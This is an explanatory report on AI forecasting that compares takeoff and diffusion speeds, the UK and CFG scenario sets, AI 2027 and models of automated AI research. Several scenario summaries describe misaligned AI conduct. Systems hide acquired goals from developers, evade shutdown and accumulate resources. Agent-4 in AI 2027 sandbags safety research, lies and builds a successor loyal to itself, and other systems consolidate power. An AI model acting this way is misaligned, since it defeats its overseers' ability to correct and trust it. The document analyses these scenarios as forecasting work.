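# AI futures from rapid acceleration to gradual change, and how present decisions affect which one happens

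## What is being forecast, and the words used for it

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern what the best systems will be able to do and how that will affect economies, governments and ordinary lives. Informed people disagree about both, sometimes by decades. Some expect AI to take over improving AI within a few years and to far surpass human abilities soon afterwards. Others expect its effects to be more like those of electricity, which took a working lifetime to change nearly everything. Many people hold positions in between.

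For anyone with a decision to make in December 2026, this disagreement is a practical problem. A minister may have to choose whether to license the largest AI models, and a university has to plan degree courses for students who will graduate in the 2030s. Neither can wait for the experts to agree. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, warn that the dispute may last until events settle it. (Language models drafted most of that report's prose, under the direction of human researchers who checked it.)

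Present conditions give some support to each side, because AI capabilities are advancing fast while the economic effects remain mild. AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In December 2025, the testing organisation METR estimated that a leading model could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. This September an AI system solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. More than a billion people use AI. Yet Sarma and colleagues report that early in 2026 AI was making some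 workers more productive but had no visible effect on economy-wide statistics. Those statistics are imprecise and slow to change, but they would look different if the economy were in upheaval.

### Two speeds

That combination makes sense if "fast or slow?" is treated as two questions, as Sarma and colleagues do. The first is how quickly capability improves, where capability means what the best AI systems can do, whether or not anyone outside the laboratory uses them. This question is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The second question is about diffusion, the spread of a capability into products, firms, public services and daily life.

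An AI capability can exist for some time inside the company that built it before it appears in widely used products, and those products can be in use for years before they affect productivity or employment. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects on productivity and employment. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

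Putting the two speeds together gives four combinations. The sentences in the table are illustrations of what life might be like in each.

| | Fast diffusion | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | An accountancy firm hands most of its work to AI in spring, and by autumn a far better system has made that one obsolete. | A laboratory runs AI scientists better than any human ones, while the hospital down the road still books appointments by telephone. |
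| **Slow takeoff** | Systems only a little better than today's handle most tax returns and insurance claims within three years. | An office worker retires in 2045 from a job with the same title it had in 2026, after two decades of steadily better software. |

Some people find fast takeoff with slow diffusion especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of what was happening until a laboratory released something. A government that watched only employment and productivity figures would be among the last to know. Slow takeoff with fast diffusion could upend whole occupations even without a dramatic jump in what AI can do.

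People disagree about how closely the two speeds move together. Those who expect a gradual takeoff generally expect capability and economic change to advance in step, while those who expect a rapid one think the two could advance at different speeds. Public discussion often overlooks this disagreement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the senior fellow Chris McGuire describes "AI takeoff" as a period in which capabilities advance so rapidly that they will transform the economy and national security. He may be right, but evidence of better models is not enough to support the economic claim, which also needs an argument about how AI will spread through the economy.

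The choice of question also shapes national strategy. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that American security circles are preparing for a sprint to build human-level AI first, when the real contest is a marathon to spread AI's use. A government that believes in the sprint has reason to concentrate funding in a few laboratories, while one that believes in the marathon might instead spend the money helping ordinary firms and public agencies use AI.

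Even if AI were very capable and society were eager to use it, how hard particular technologies are to build would remain uncertain. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, accepts that AI might improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but argues that hardly anyone has worked out what would follow for technologies such as molecular nanotechnology. It proposes choosing a specific technology, fixing assumptions about how many AI workers there are and what physical equipment they control, and then estimating the development time. Until someone does that work, a forecast of vastly superhuman AI by 2030 is very little help in predicting whether nanotechnology would follow in 2032 or 2060.

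### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions and use one that is nearly the same as this. A stricter one requires AI to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another is based on scores in ten areas of mental ability taken from psychology, on which the 2023 model GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. "Transformative AI" means AI that has changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, regardless of how it compares with people.

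A forecast date for AGI can shift by decades depending on how AGI is defined, so readers need to know which definition it uses. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The essay *AGI is not a milestone* raises a deeper objection to the term. People care about AGI because of its presumed effects but have to define it by properties of the system, and the link between the two is loose and depends on where the system is used. On this argument, nobody can tell on release day whether a system will prove transformative, so the label can only be applied meaningfully in hindsight. This is a good reason to keep phrases like "when AGI arrives" out of laws and contracts, but a weaker reason to ignore capability thresholds, because some of them matter before adoption begins. A model that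 can help design a dangerous pathogen, for example, is a concern as soon as it exists. Specific abilities make better triggers than AGI does. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for instance, the ability to autonomously complete software projects that last several weeks.

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does that research faster. AI already writes code and helps design experiments for its successors, but Sarma and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" only for systems that automate all or nearly all of AI research and development.

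These ideas often appear together, but Williams separates them into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the other two. Williams thinks even the strongest sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale of these changes, not their direction.

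*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI rapidly improving itself, while *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread slowly. The two sides agree on more than their public disputes suggest, and Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets out what they share. It defines "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Before strong AGI, both sides expect AI to spread through the economy fairly gradually. They also expect research to speed up only moderately, because automating one part of the work leaves the other parts as bottlenecks.

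If so, the mild economic effects seen so far are poor evidence against a fast future, since people who predict one also expected mild effects at this stage. The shared account also describes AI as mostly a tool that can't work alone for long periods. That part has begun to look less accurate now that agents can finish a day's work unaided.

### Sixty years of argument

The idea of a runaway process goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of the cleverest person (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff. He expected AI to speed up AI research slightly, then modestly,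 then dramatically, so weaker systems would already have changed the world by the time human-level AI appeared. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's formal economic model of takeoff speed. The model's median estimate was about three years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them.

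These writers measured different things, so comparing their numbers can mislead. According to AI Impacts' summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom timed the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence and called it fast only if it took minutes to days. Christiano instead uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has had in living memory.

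Davidson's three years cover an earlier period, which ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson's best guess for the passage from AGI to superintelligence, which is what takeoff means here, was less than a year. The three-year figure doesn't measure diffusion either. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority, and the model ignores the delays between developing AI and deploying it.

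So gradual change can be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where each millimetre takes you only slightly lower but the descent is still terrifying.

### Scenarios, forecasts and plans

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, with or without a probability. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* contains five, which its team built by combining uncertainties such as how fast capability will improve and who will have access to the best models. The team expects the real future to mix elements of several. A forecast is a statement about the future with a probability or range. A plan sets out what someone will do and, ideally, what would make them change it.

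People often read scenarios as forecasts. A detailed story is easier to picture than a vague one, but each added detail makes the story less likely to come true exactly as written. *AI 2027* could be wrong about many details and still be right that AI will soon automate AI research.

Sarma and colleagues want planners to treat forecasts somewhat as defence ministries treat contingencies, preparing for plausible and serious outcomes without first agreeing on how likely they are. This is sound advice about what to prepare for, but it is less useful for deciding how much to spend on each preparation, because dividing a budget between preparations for sudden and gradual change requires at least rough probabilities.

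The most useful probabilities for a decision-maker are conditional. A conditional forecast states how likely something is if some other thing happens, and when that other thing is a choice it can be written P(future | decision), the probability of the future given the decision. An ordinary forecast blends such numbers together. For a law that a government may or may not pass,

P(harm) = P(harm | law) × P(law) + P(harm | no law) × P(no law).

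Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on a power grid within five years, and thinks a law requiring security tests has a 50% chance of passing. The risk might be 20% with or without the law, which would make the law useless against this danger. It could also be 5% with the law and 35% without it, which averages to 20% as well, and then the law would remove most of the danger. A legislator needs the separate figures to weigh each possible outcome by its probability under each choice.

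Such numbers should be read carefully, because governments tend to pass strict laws when they are already frightened. A forecaster who hears that a law has passed may reasonably conclude that the danger was greater than it seemed, and raise their estimate of the chance of an attack. A legislator instead wants to know how the risk would change if the law passed and everything else stayed the same. The British scenarios suit this purpose because they leave out any UK government intervention, so officials can add a proposed policy to one of the five futures and ask what would change.

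Forecasts can also change what they describe. Moore's Law began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target that the semiconductor industry planned its investment around. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A widely believed forecast of AGI by 2030 could likewise attract money and talent that speed up its development, or alarm a government into passing a law that slows it.

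## Building a set of scenarios that covers the range

Planners usually write several scenarios because one cannot represent a range of possible futures, but it is difficult to choose which ones to write. Most people asked for three would think of a good future, a bad one and something in between. They might miss a future in which AI is safe but ruinous for workers, or one in which it is disappointing but still dangerous. The UK government used a more systematic method for its AI scenarios and published the steps.

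### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. The team chose five factors that were very important and very uncertain: how capable AI would become; who would own it, who would have access to it and what would hold it back; how safe it would be; how widely people would use it; and how countries would behave towards each other.

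For each factor, the team described two outcomes for 2030 that were extreme but still plausible. Five factors with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team then checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative before the team wrote any full narratives.

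Foresight specialists call this morphological analysis. It makes people consider combinations they would not have thought of, and it leaves a record that critics can check. It still depends heavily on judgement, because somebody has to decide what is implausible, and a sensible person might rule out a surprising future by mistake. The experts also voted for variety rather than likelihood, so the five they chose are not necessarily the most probable of the 32.

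In June 2026 the government published a revised set with six factors: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Labour displacement used to be part of adoption, but how widely people use AI is a different question from what it does to their jobs. Each factor now has a five-point scale covering the range the team considers plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than in mid-2026, and a security score of 5 still allows for some malicious use.

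Six five-point scales allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, far too many to compare by hand, so the team instead reworked the 2023 set of scenarios. It raised the adoption score of the mass-unemployment scenario from 3 to 5, because AI can't replace workers on that scale unless a great many firms use it. It also renamed the slowest scenario from "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn", because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

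### Five futures for 2030

These are the scores for the five scenarios. A high job displacement score means AI mostly replaces workers, and a low score means it mostly helps them.

| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
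| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power, good training data and better model designs. AI writes nearly all code and matches a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. Job losses mostly affect junior staff doing routine tasks, and some firms simply hire fewer people. AI agents occasionally delete someone's emails or get tricked by attackers, but defences generally keep up. AI spreads about as fast as electricity did in the early twentieth century.

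Open Frontier has the same capability score, but conditions are much worse. Conflict has disrupted chip supplies, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers, most of whom find other work, often for much less money. Criminals and hostile states use open-weight models to run hacking campaigns that last weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of a system altogether, and some of these systems have accumulated resources and evaded shutdown.

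In Augmented Growth, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can complete projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer. Even so, unemployment is stable. Law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, new jobs overseeing AI appear, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. But many workers can no longer do their jobs when the AI fails. Security gets the top score because dangerous incidents earlier in the decade led to technical progress, though nobody can be sure that every country is following the agreed standards.

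Transformation Economy has equally capable AI, but firms mostly use it to replace people. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment rises to recession levels. AI safety goes fairly well, in that the systems generally do what their operators intend. But even growth is disappointing, because people without jobs spend less and much of the profit from a market dominated by two American companies leaves Britain.

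In Take-Off, AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Unemployment rises above recession levels while the economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom. Security gets the lowest score. During training, the leading system acquired goals that it successfully hides from its developers. Officials and executives dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing a race with China, and the system now controls critical infrastructure.

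The set's most useful feature is that two pairs of scenarios have the same capability score but different job displacement scores. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but 1 and 3 for displacement. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, but 2 and 4 for displacement. So a minister who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still not know how many people it would put out of work. The pairs don't show what causes the difference, because access, adoption and cooperation also vary within each pair.

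### Futures missing from the British set

The five scenarios leave gaps, and one of the largest is highly capable AI that few organisations use, which includes the worrying combination of fast takeoff and slow diffusion. The three scenarios that score 3 or more for capability all score 4 or 5 for adoption, because the UK government's team generally assumed that better AI would attract more users. The team acknowledges that restricted access, regulation or organisational habits could prevent this.

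The set also lacks a scenario in which a rapid takeoff goes well. The only scenario with the top capability score has the bottom score for both security and cooperation. The team chose that combination, and the method doesn't show that very rapid progress leads to loss of control, though a reader could easily conclude that it does.

The set also leaves out the extremes. In the slow scenarios, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. Agents already finish tasks that take a day or more, so if progress stopped completely in 2027, AI would be near or below the bottom of the range. The slow scenarios also describe AI in 2030 as limited at producing new insights, which is hard to reconcile with this year's results in mathematics. At the fast end, the narratives stop in 2030, and a threat to human existence appears only as the most extreme possibility in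 Take-Off's short outlook to 2040.

People who use the scenarios can narrow the range further. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted them for its own planning, it kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it thought the important question for the health system was how to use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. This saved effort and let the department examine each future in more detail. But a hospital plan tested only against those three could fail badly if AI progress slowed. For example, hospitals might have trained too few radiologists because they expected AI to do the work.

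### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, used a similar method with more factors. CFG's researchers started with 25 and kept nine that would change major decisions and depended on each other as little as possible. They dropped job losses, for example, because these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. They then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster. Another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, would sign a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models.

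Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers removed pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. They then revised these with 20 experts, excluding people with direct ties to the AI industry.

The result, CFG's *The future of AI*, describes five futures with two endings each. The futures differ in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly, and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control its development.

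- In **Plateau**, AI runs short of good training data and settles into useful but narrow work.
- In **Big AI**, a few American companies sell capable agents and come to dominate the market. One ending gives Europe a competitive alternative. In the other, American firms suspend their services in the EU during a dispute over regulation.
- In **Diplomacy**, alarming incidents lead governments to cooperate, and the result is either a stable licensing system or a pause that breaks down.
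- In **Arms Race**, the United States and China compete through large state-backed projects. The original version ended in open conflict, but the experts pointed out that the two countries might avoid fighting, so the researchers added an ending with a long stand-off.
- In **Take-off**, AI improves explosively, and in one ending AI systems try to consolidate their own power.

Plateau is a good example of how the endings work. In 2027 the leading company trains a model with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. If the result is mediocre, investors pull out, and society gets several calm years to learn to use the AI it already has. If the model succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable open-weight model, someone removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Nobody can predict which will happen, and governments can't choose, but they can strengthen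 the computer security of hospitals and town halls beforehand.

The dates make the scenarios easy to check. Plateau describes progress flattening by late 2026, which has not happened, though progress could still flatten later.

CFG acknowledges that it left out futures in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The set includes harmless open models, but only weaker ones. CFG didn't consider the omitted futures unlikely, but it wanted a manageable number of scenarios and thought misuse was more relevant to policy. That choice is reasonable for someone preparing for cyberattacks, but it would mislead a legislator deciding whether to ban open-weight models, who needs to see the futures in which a ban would achieve nothing.

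### One story with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single dated story. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. According to the foreword, they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people. Their stated aim was predictive accuracy, which neither CFG nor the British team attempted.

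The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains its AI to be especially good at AI research. Each model speeds up development of the next. The table gives the speed of algorithmic progress (finding better ways to use the same computing power) relative to what people could achieve without AI.

| Date in the story | Model | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
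| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | about 50 times |

Agent-3 is a superhuman programmer, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up thirtyfold. The step up from Agent-2 is still small, because research also needs computing power for experiments and extra coding brings diminishing returns. The later jump to 50 times therefore depends on AI becoming better than any human at deciding which experiments are worth running. Whether this could happen between March and September is one of the most important points on which a reader might disagree with the story.

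While this loop is running, in February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and American officials become preoccupied with keeping the US lead. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's training rewards success at difficult tasks but often can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with goals its developers never intended. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been secretly doing it badly.

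The scenario branches in October 2027, after a whistleblower has leaked the evidence against Agent-4. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using it. Some researchers warn that continuing could lead to an AI takeover. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the leading Chinese company is only two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes superficial fixes, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the American government and helps run a huge military build-up. In 2029 it agrees to a sham peace treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and a joint system that shares their goals replaces them both. In mid-2030 that system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

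In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers cut the links between copies of Agent-4, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable model that reasons in plain English, so that people can check its plans. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the government transfers to it most of the computing power of five rival American companies. Superintelligence still arrives, in April 2028, but this time it does what its overseers want. Most people become far better off, while a small committee of executives and officials holds enormous power.

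Only two people would have to change their votes to turn one ending into the other. This shows dramatically that decisions matter, but it can draw attention to the wrong ones. By October 2027 the committee's options are poor largely because of earlier choices, such as OpenBrain's decisions to keep its best models secret and to rely on Agent-4 for its security. The story has no branches at those points, although a government could have intervened more easily then.

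A single story also has to fix assumptions that a set of scenarios could vary. In *AI 2027*, one company, OpenBrain, is well ahead of its American rivals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an alternative story also from the AI Futures Project, instead gives OpenBrain two competitors that are only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be close to the lead at the start of 2026.

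The AI Futures Project explains in its notes that 2027, the year in the scenario's title, was roughly the authors' most likely year for AGI, while their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. The median can be later than the most likely year because the possible dates extend much further after that year than before it. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2030. The authors also thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be five times faster or slower, so that year's events might take ten weeks or five years.

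The authors meant the story as a prediction, so they did not endorse either ending. They made their recommendations later, in a plan called AI 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown.

### The price of detail

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly added detail makes a story less likely. The probability that a whole chain of events happens is

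P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

A story can seem convincing at every step and still probably be wrong. If it has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance given all the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% per step, the probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Sceptics sometimes misuse this arithmetic by treating the steps as independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will automate coding by 2028 and a 50% chance that it will automate the rest of AI research by 2030. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of both. But automating coding would make the later step much more likely. If the chance of automating the rest of research rises to 90% once AI has automated coding, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%.

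An outcome is also more probable than any single route to it. If one detailed story has an 11% chance, and five others that lead to the same outcome have a 5% chance each, the outcome has a 36% chance (assuming no two of the stories can both come true). To judge a story like *AI 2027*, it helps to remove one step at a time and ask whether the ending still follows. Without the theft of Agent-2, the United States and China could still end up in a race. If AI never learned to choose good experiments, research would speed up far less, and the rest of the story would take much longer or not happen.

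A detailed story is less likely to come true, but its reasoning is easier to check. A critic can point to the month in which it becomes implausible, and anyone can later compare it with events. The British narratives are harder to criticise in this way because they mostly describe conditions in 2030 rather than how the world got there. But their breadth makes them more useful to a department that wants to know whether a plan depends on a single view of the future.

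### Scenarios without probabilities

Both CFG and the UK government declined to say how likely their scenarios were. The UK government's scenarios would have to be redrawn before percentages made sense. They overlap, the world could move from one to another, and they don't cover every possibility, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. Surveys that ask experts for probabilities use broader categories, such as slow, moderate and rapid progress.

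A set of scenarios without probabilities can still be used to test a policy. For example, a government might top up the wages of people who lose their jobs to AI and have to take lower-paid work. In Slow Burn, this would help a limited number of people at a modest cost, but in Transformation Economy, demand would be enormous just as tax revenue from wages was falling. A finance ministry would want to know that before promising the scheme, however likely it thought each scenario was.

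But the ministry could not use the set to find out whether a tax on automation would make Transformation Economy less likely. That would require P(future | decision), the probability of each future given a decision, and the scenarios provide neither probabilities nor a model of how a tax would change them. The British team encourages officials to ask whether a proposal makes some futures more likely, but officials need other sources to answer that question.

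The scenarios also leave out any UK government response, which makes the futures look bleaker than they might be, since a real government would almost certainly act if unemployment reached recession levels. Other governments do act in the scenarios. The US government controls access to the best models in Take-Off, and allied countries agree on safety standards in Augmented Growth. An American official would therefore have to remove the US government's decisions from the scenarios before using the scenarios to test new decisions.

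## Judging whether AI will speed up AI research

The fastest scenarios, such as *AI 2027* and the British and CFG take-off scenarios, depend on AI taking over the work of AI researchers and speeding it up. If the speedup turns out to be small, superintelligence within a few years becomes much less likely, although AI could still improve quickly as companies buy more chips. Nobody has yet seen the full effect, so the evidence is indirect.

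### How the feedback loop works

Much AI research consists of finding better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computing power. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, and after some months the copies halve the computing power each one needs. The laboratory can now run 20,000 copies on the same chips, and the larger team starts looking for the next improvement. It could instead use the savings to run smarter copies. Either way, it gets more research done without waiting for new chip factories.

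Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which can keep progress from accelerating. If the second halving takes four times as much work as the first, a team twice the size will need twice as long to find it. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, the bigger team will find it in less time than the first took, and progress will accelerate.

A simple model expresses this with a single number, r. Let S be the quality of the software, measured by how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply, and let I be all the research effort so far. Then

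S = I^r

which means that each doubling of cumulative effort produces r doublings of software quality. Once AI does all the research, the effort per month grows in proportion to S. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI workforce is now twice as large, so the doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. When r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and people call the result a software intelligence explosion. When r is below 1, each doubling is slower. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

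| Doubling of software quality | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Third | 9.5 | 12 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 8.5 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 7.6 | 12 | 39.4 |
| **All five** | **about 48** | **60** | **about 118** |

Five doublings, which make the software 32 times better, take four years at r = 1.2 and almost ten at r = 0.7. There must be some limit to how efficient software can become, and the model is only useful well short of it. If the r = 1.2 column continued forever, the doublings would get so short that infinitely many would fit into about nine years, which is impossible.

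Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down, so r = 1 does not separate a fast future from a slow one, though people sometimes treat it that way. If there were enough AI researchers at the start for the first doubling to take two months instead of 12, five doublings would take about 20 months at r = 0.7, even though each would take longer than the last.

The model also holds the number of chips constant, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes as a conservative assumption. If the stock of chips doubled every year and AI did all the research, software with r = 0.7 would eventually double at a steady rate of about 2.3 times a year. So even if r is below 1, which rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, progress could still be very rapid while companies keep building data centres.

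### How little is known about r

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of research effort in a field with the growth of its software efficiency. They have done this for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The estimates cover wide ranges on both sides of 1, with a good deal of the probability above it.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue from such evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. A follow-up from the same organisation, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the field's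 recent yearly gains from better software and more computing power combined. These estimates of an explosion's size don't cover when AI will be able to do the research.

The data don't justify much confidence in estimates of r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the estimates come from a period when companies were also multiplying their computing power. Suppose a laboratory's algorithms improve rapidly after it doubles its number of researchers and gives them ten times as many chips. An estimate that credits the researchers with all of the improvement will overstate r. If chips then became scarce, progress would be slower than the estimate implied.

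Existing estimates also measure how efficiently companies can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently it can run the trained model. Nobody knows whether research effort improves the two at the same rate. Most estimates ignore improvements from better tools for AI agents and from post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a huge body of text. They also rely on rough proxies for the amount of research labour, which could make their values of r too high or too low. Researchers have validated them only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

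Values of 0.7 and 1.2 are both plausible given this evidence, and the table shows how different their outcomes would be. Anyone who is confident that the loop will or won't explode must be relying mainly on something other than this evidence.

### Experiments that labour cannot replace

The main objection to the simple model is that it treats research as only thinking. AI researchers also have to train models to find out whether their ideas work, which takes chips and time. Epoch AI acknowledges that if better software doesn't greatly reduce what these experiments require, the model overstates the case for an explosion.

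The cost of such a bottleneck is easy to calculate. Imagine a team that spends four days of every working week writing code and analysing results, and one day waiting for an experiment to run. AI makes the first four days of work ten times faster, so they now take 0.4 days. The wait still takes a day. The team finishes a week's work in 1.4 days, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same,

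overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s).

With f = 0.8 and s = 10, this gives 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6. Even infinitely fast AI coders would make the team only five times faster, because the day of waiting would remain. To make research 50 times faster, as in *AI 2027*, AI would have to speed up at least 98% of it.

One reply from people who expect a fast takeoff is that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power that training runs and experiments need, so a laboratory with the same chips can run more of them each year. This helps less if researchers need the freed computing power to test their ideas on ever larger models.

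Another reply is that AI could choose better experiments. Researchers waste a lot of computing power on ideas that don't work, and someone with excellent judgement can learn more from ten experiments than a novice can from a hundred. Laboratories with a huge amount of AI labour could also switch to kinds of research that need a lot of thought but few chips. These arguments are plausible, but they depend on AI becoming very good at judging research, which is a different skill from writing code.

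The fraction f can also rise. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa models an especially strict form of the bottleneck, in which work that AI can do takes no time, people have to do the rest, and AI never automates 100% of research. Labour then speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). Kwa assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which would mean AI was making research labour 1.33 to 2 times as fast. At f = 99%, it would be 100 times as fast.

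In the median simulation, automation reaches 99% around 2032. Most simulations have research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, partly because computing power also keeps growing. Kwa finds that, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it, automation reaches 99% after 2036 only if returns diminish steeply and automation proceeds slowly.

So a bottleneck need not make the future slow, provided it keeps shrinking. Kwa's model is weakest here because it assumes that f, the automated share of research, rises along a smooth curve as AI improves. Kwa also describes the model's inputs as "basically educated guesses". If the last 10% of research were much harder to automate than the first 90%, the speed-up would stay near tenfold for a long time. A better test would track how much of each research task AI can automate. Epoch AI has begun to do this by listing more than sixty tasks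 that make up AI research and rating how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5.

### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed public attempt to put all this together is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Some of its 33 parameters are based on data, and the group guessed the others. The group runs the model many times with different values to get a range of outcomes. The model uses the following milestones.

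| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| **Automated coder** | Replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company |
| **Superhuman AI researcher** | Replace all its human researchers too, with judgement equal to the best of them |
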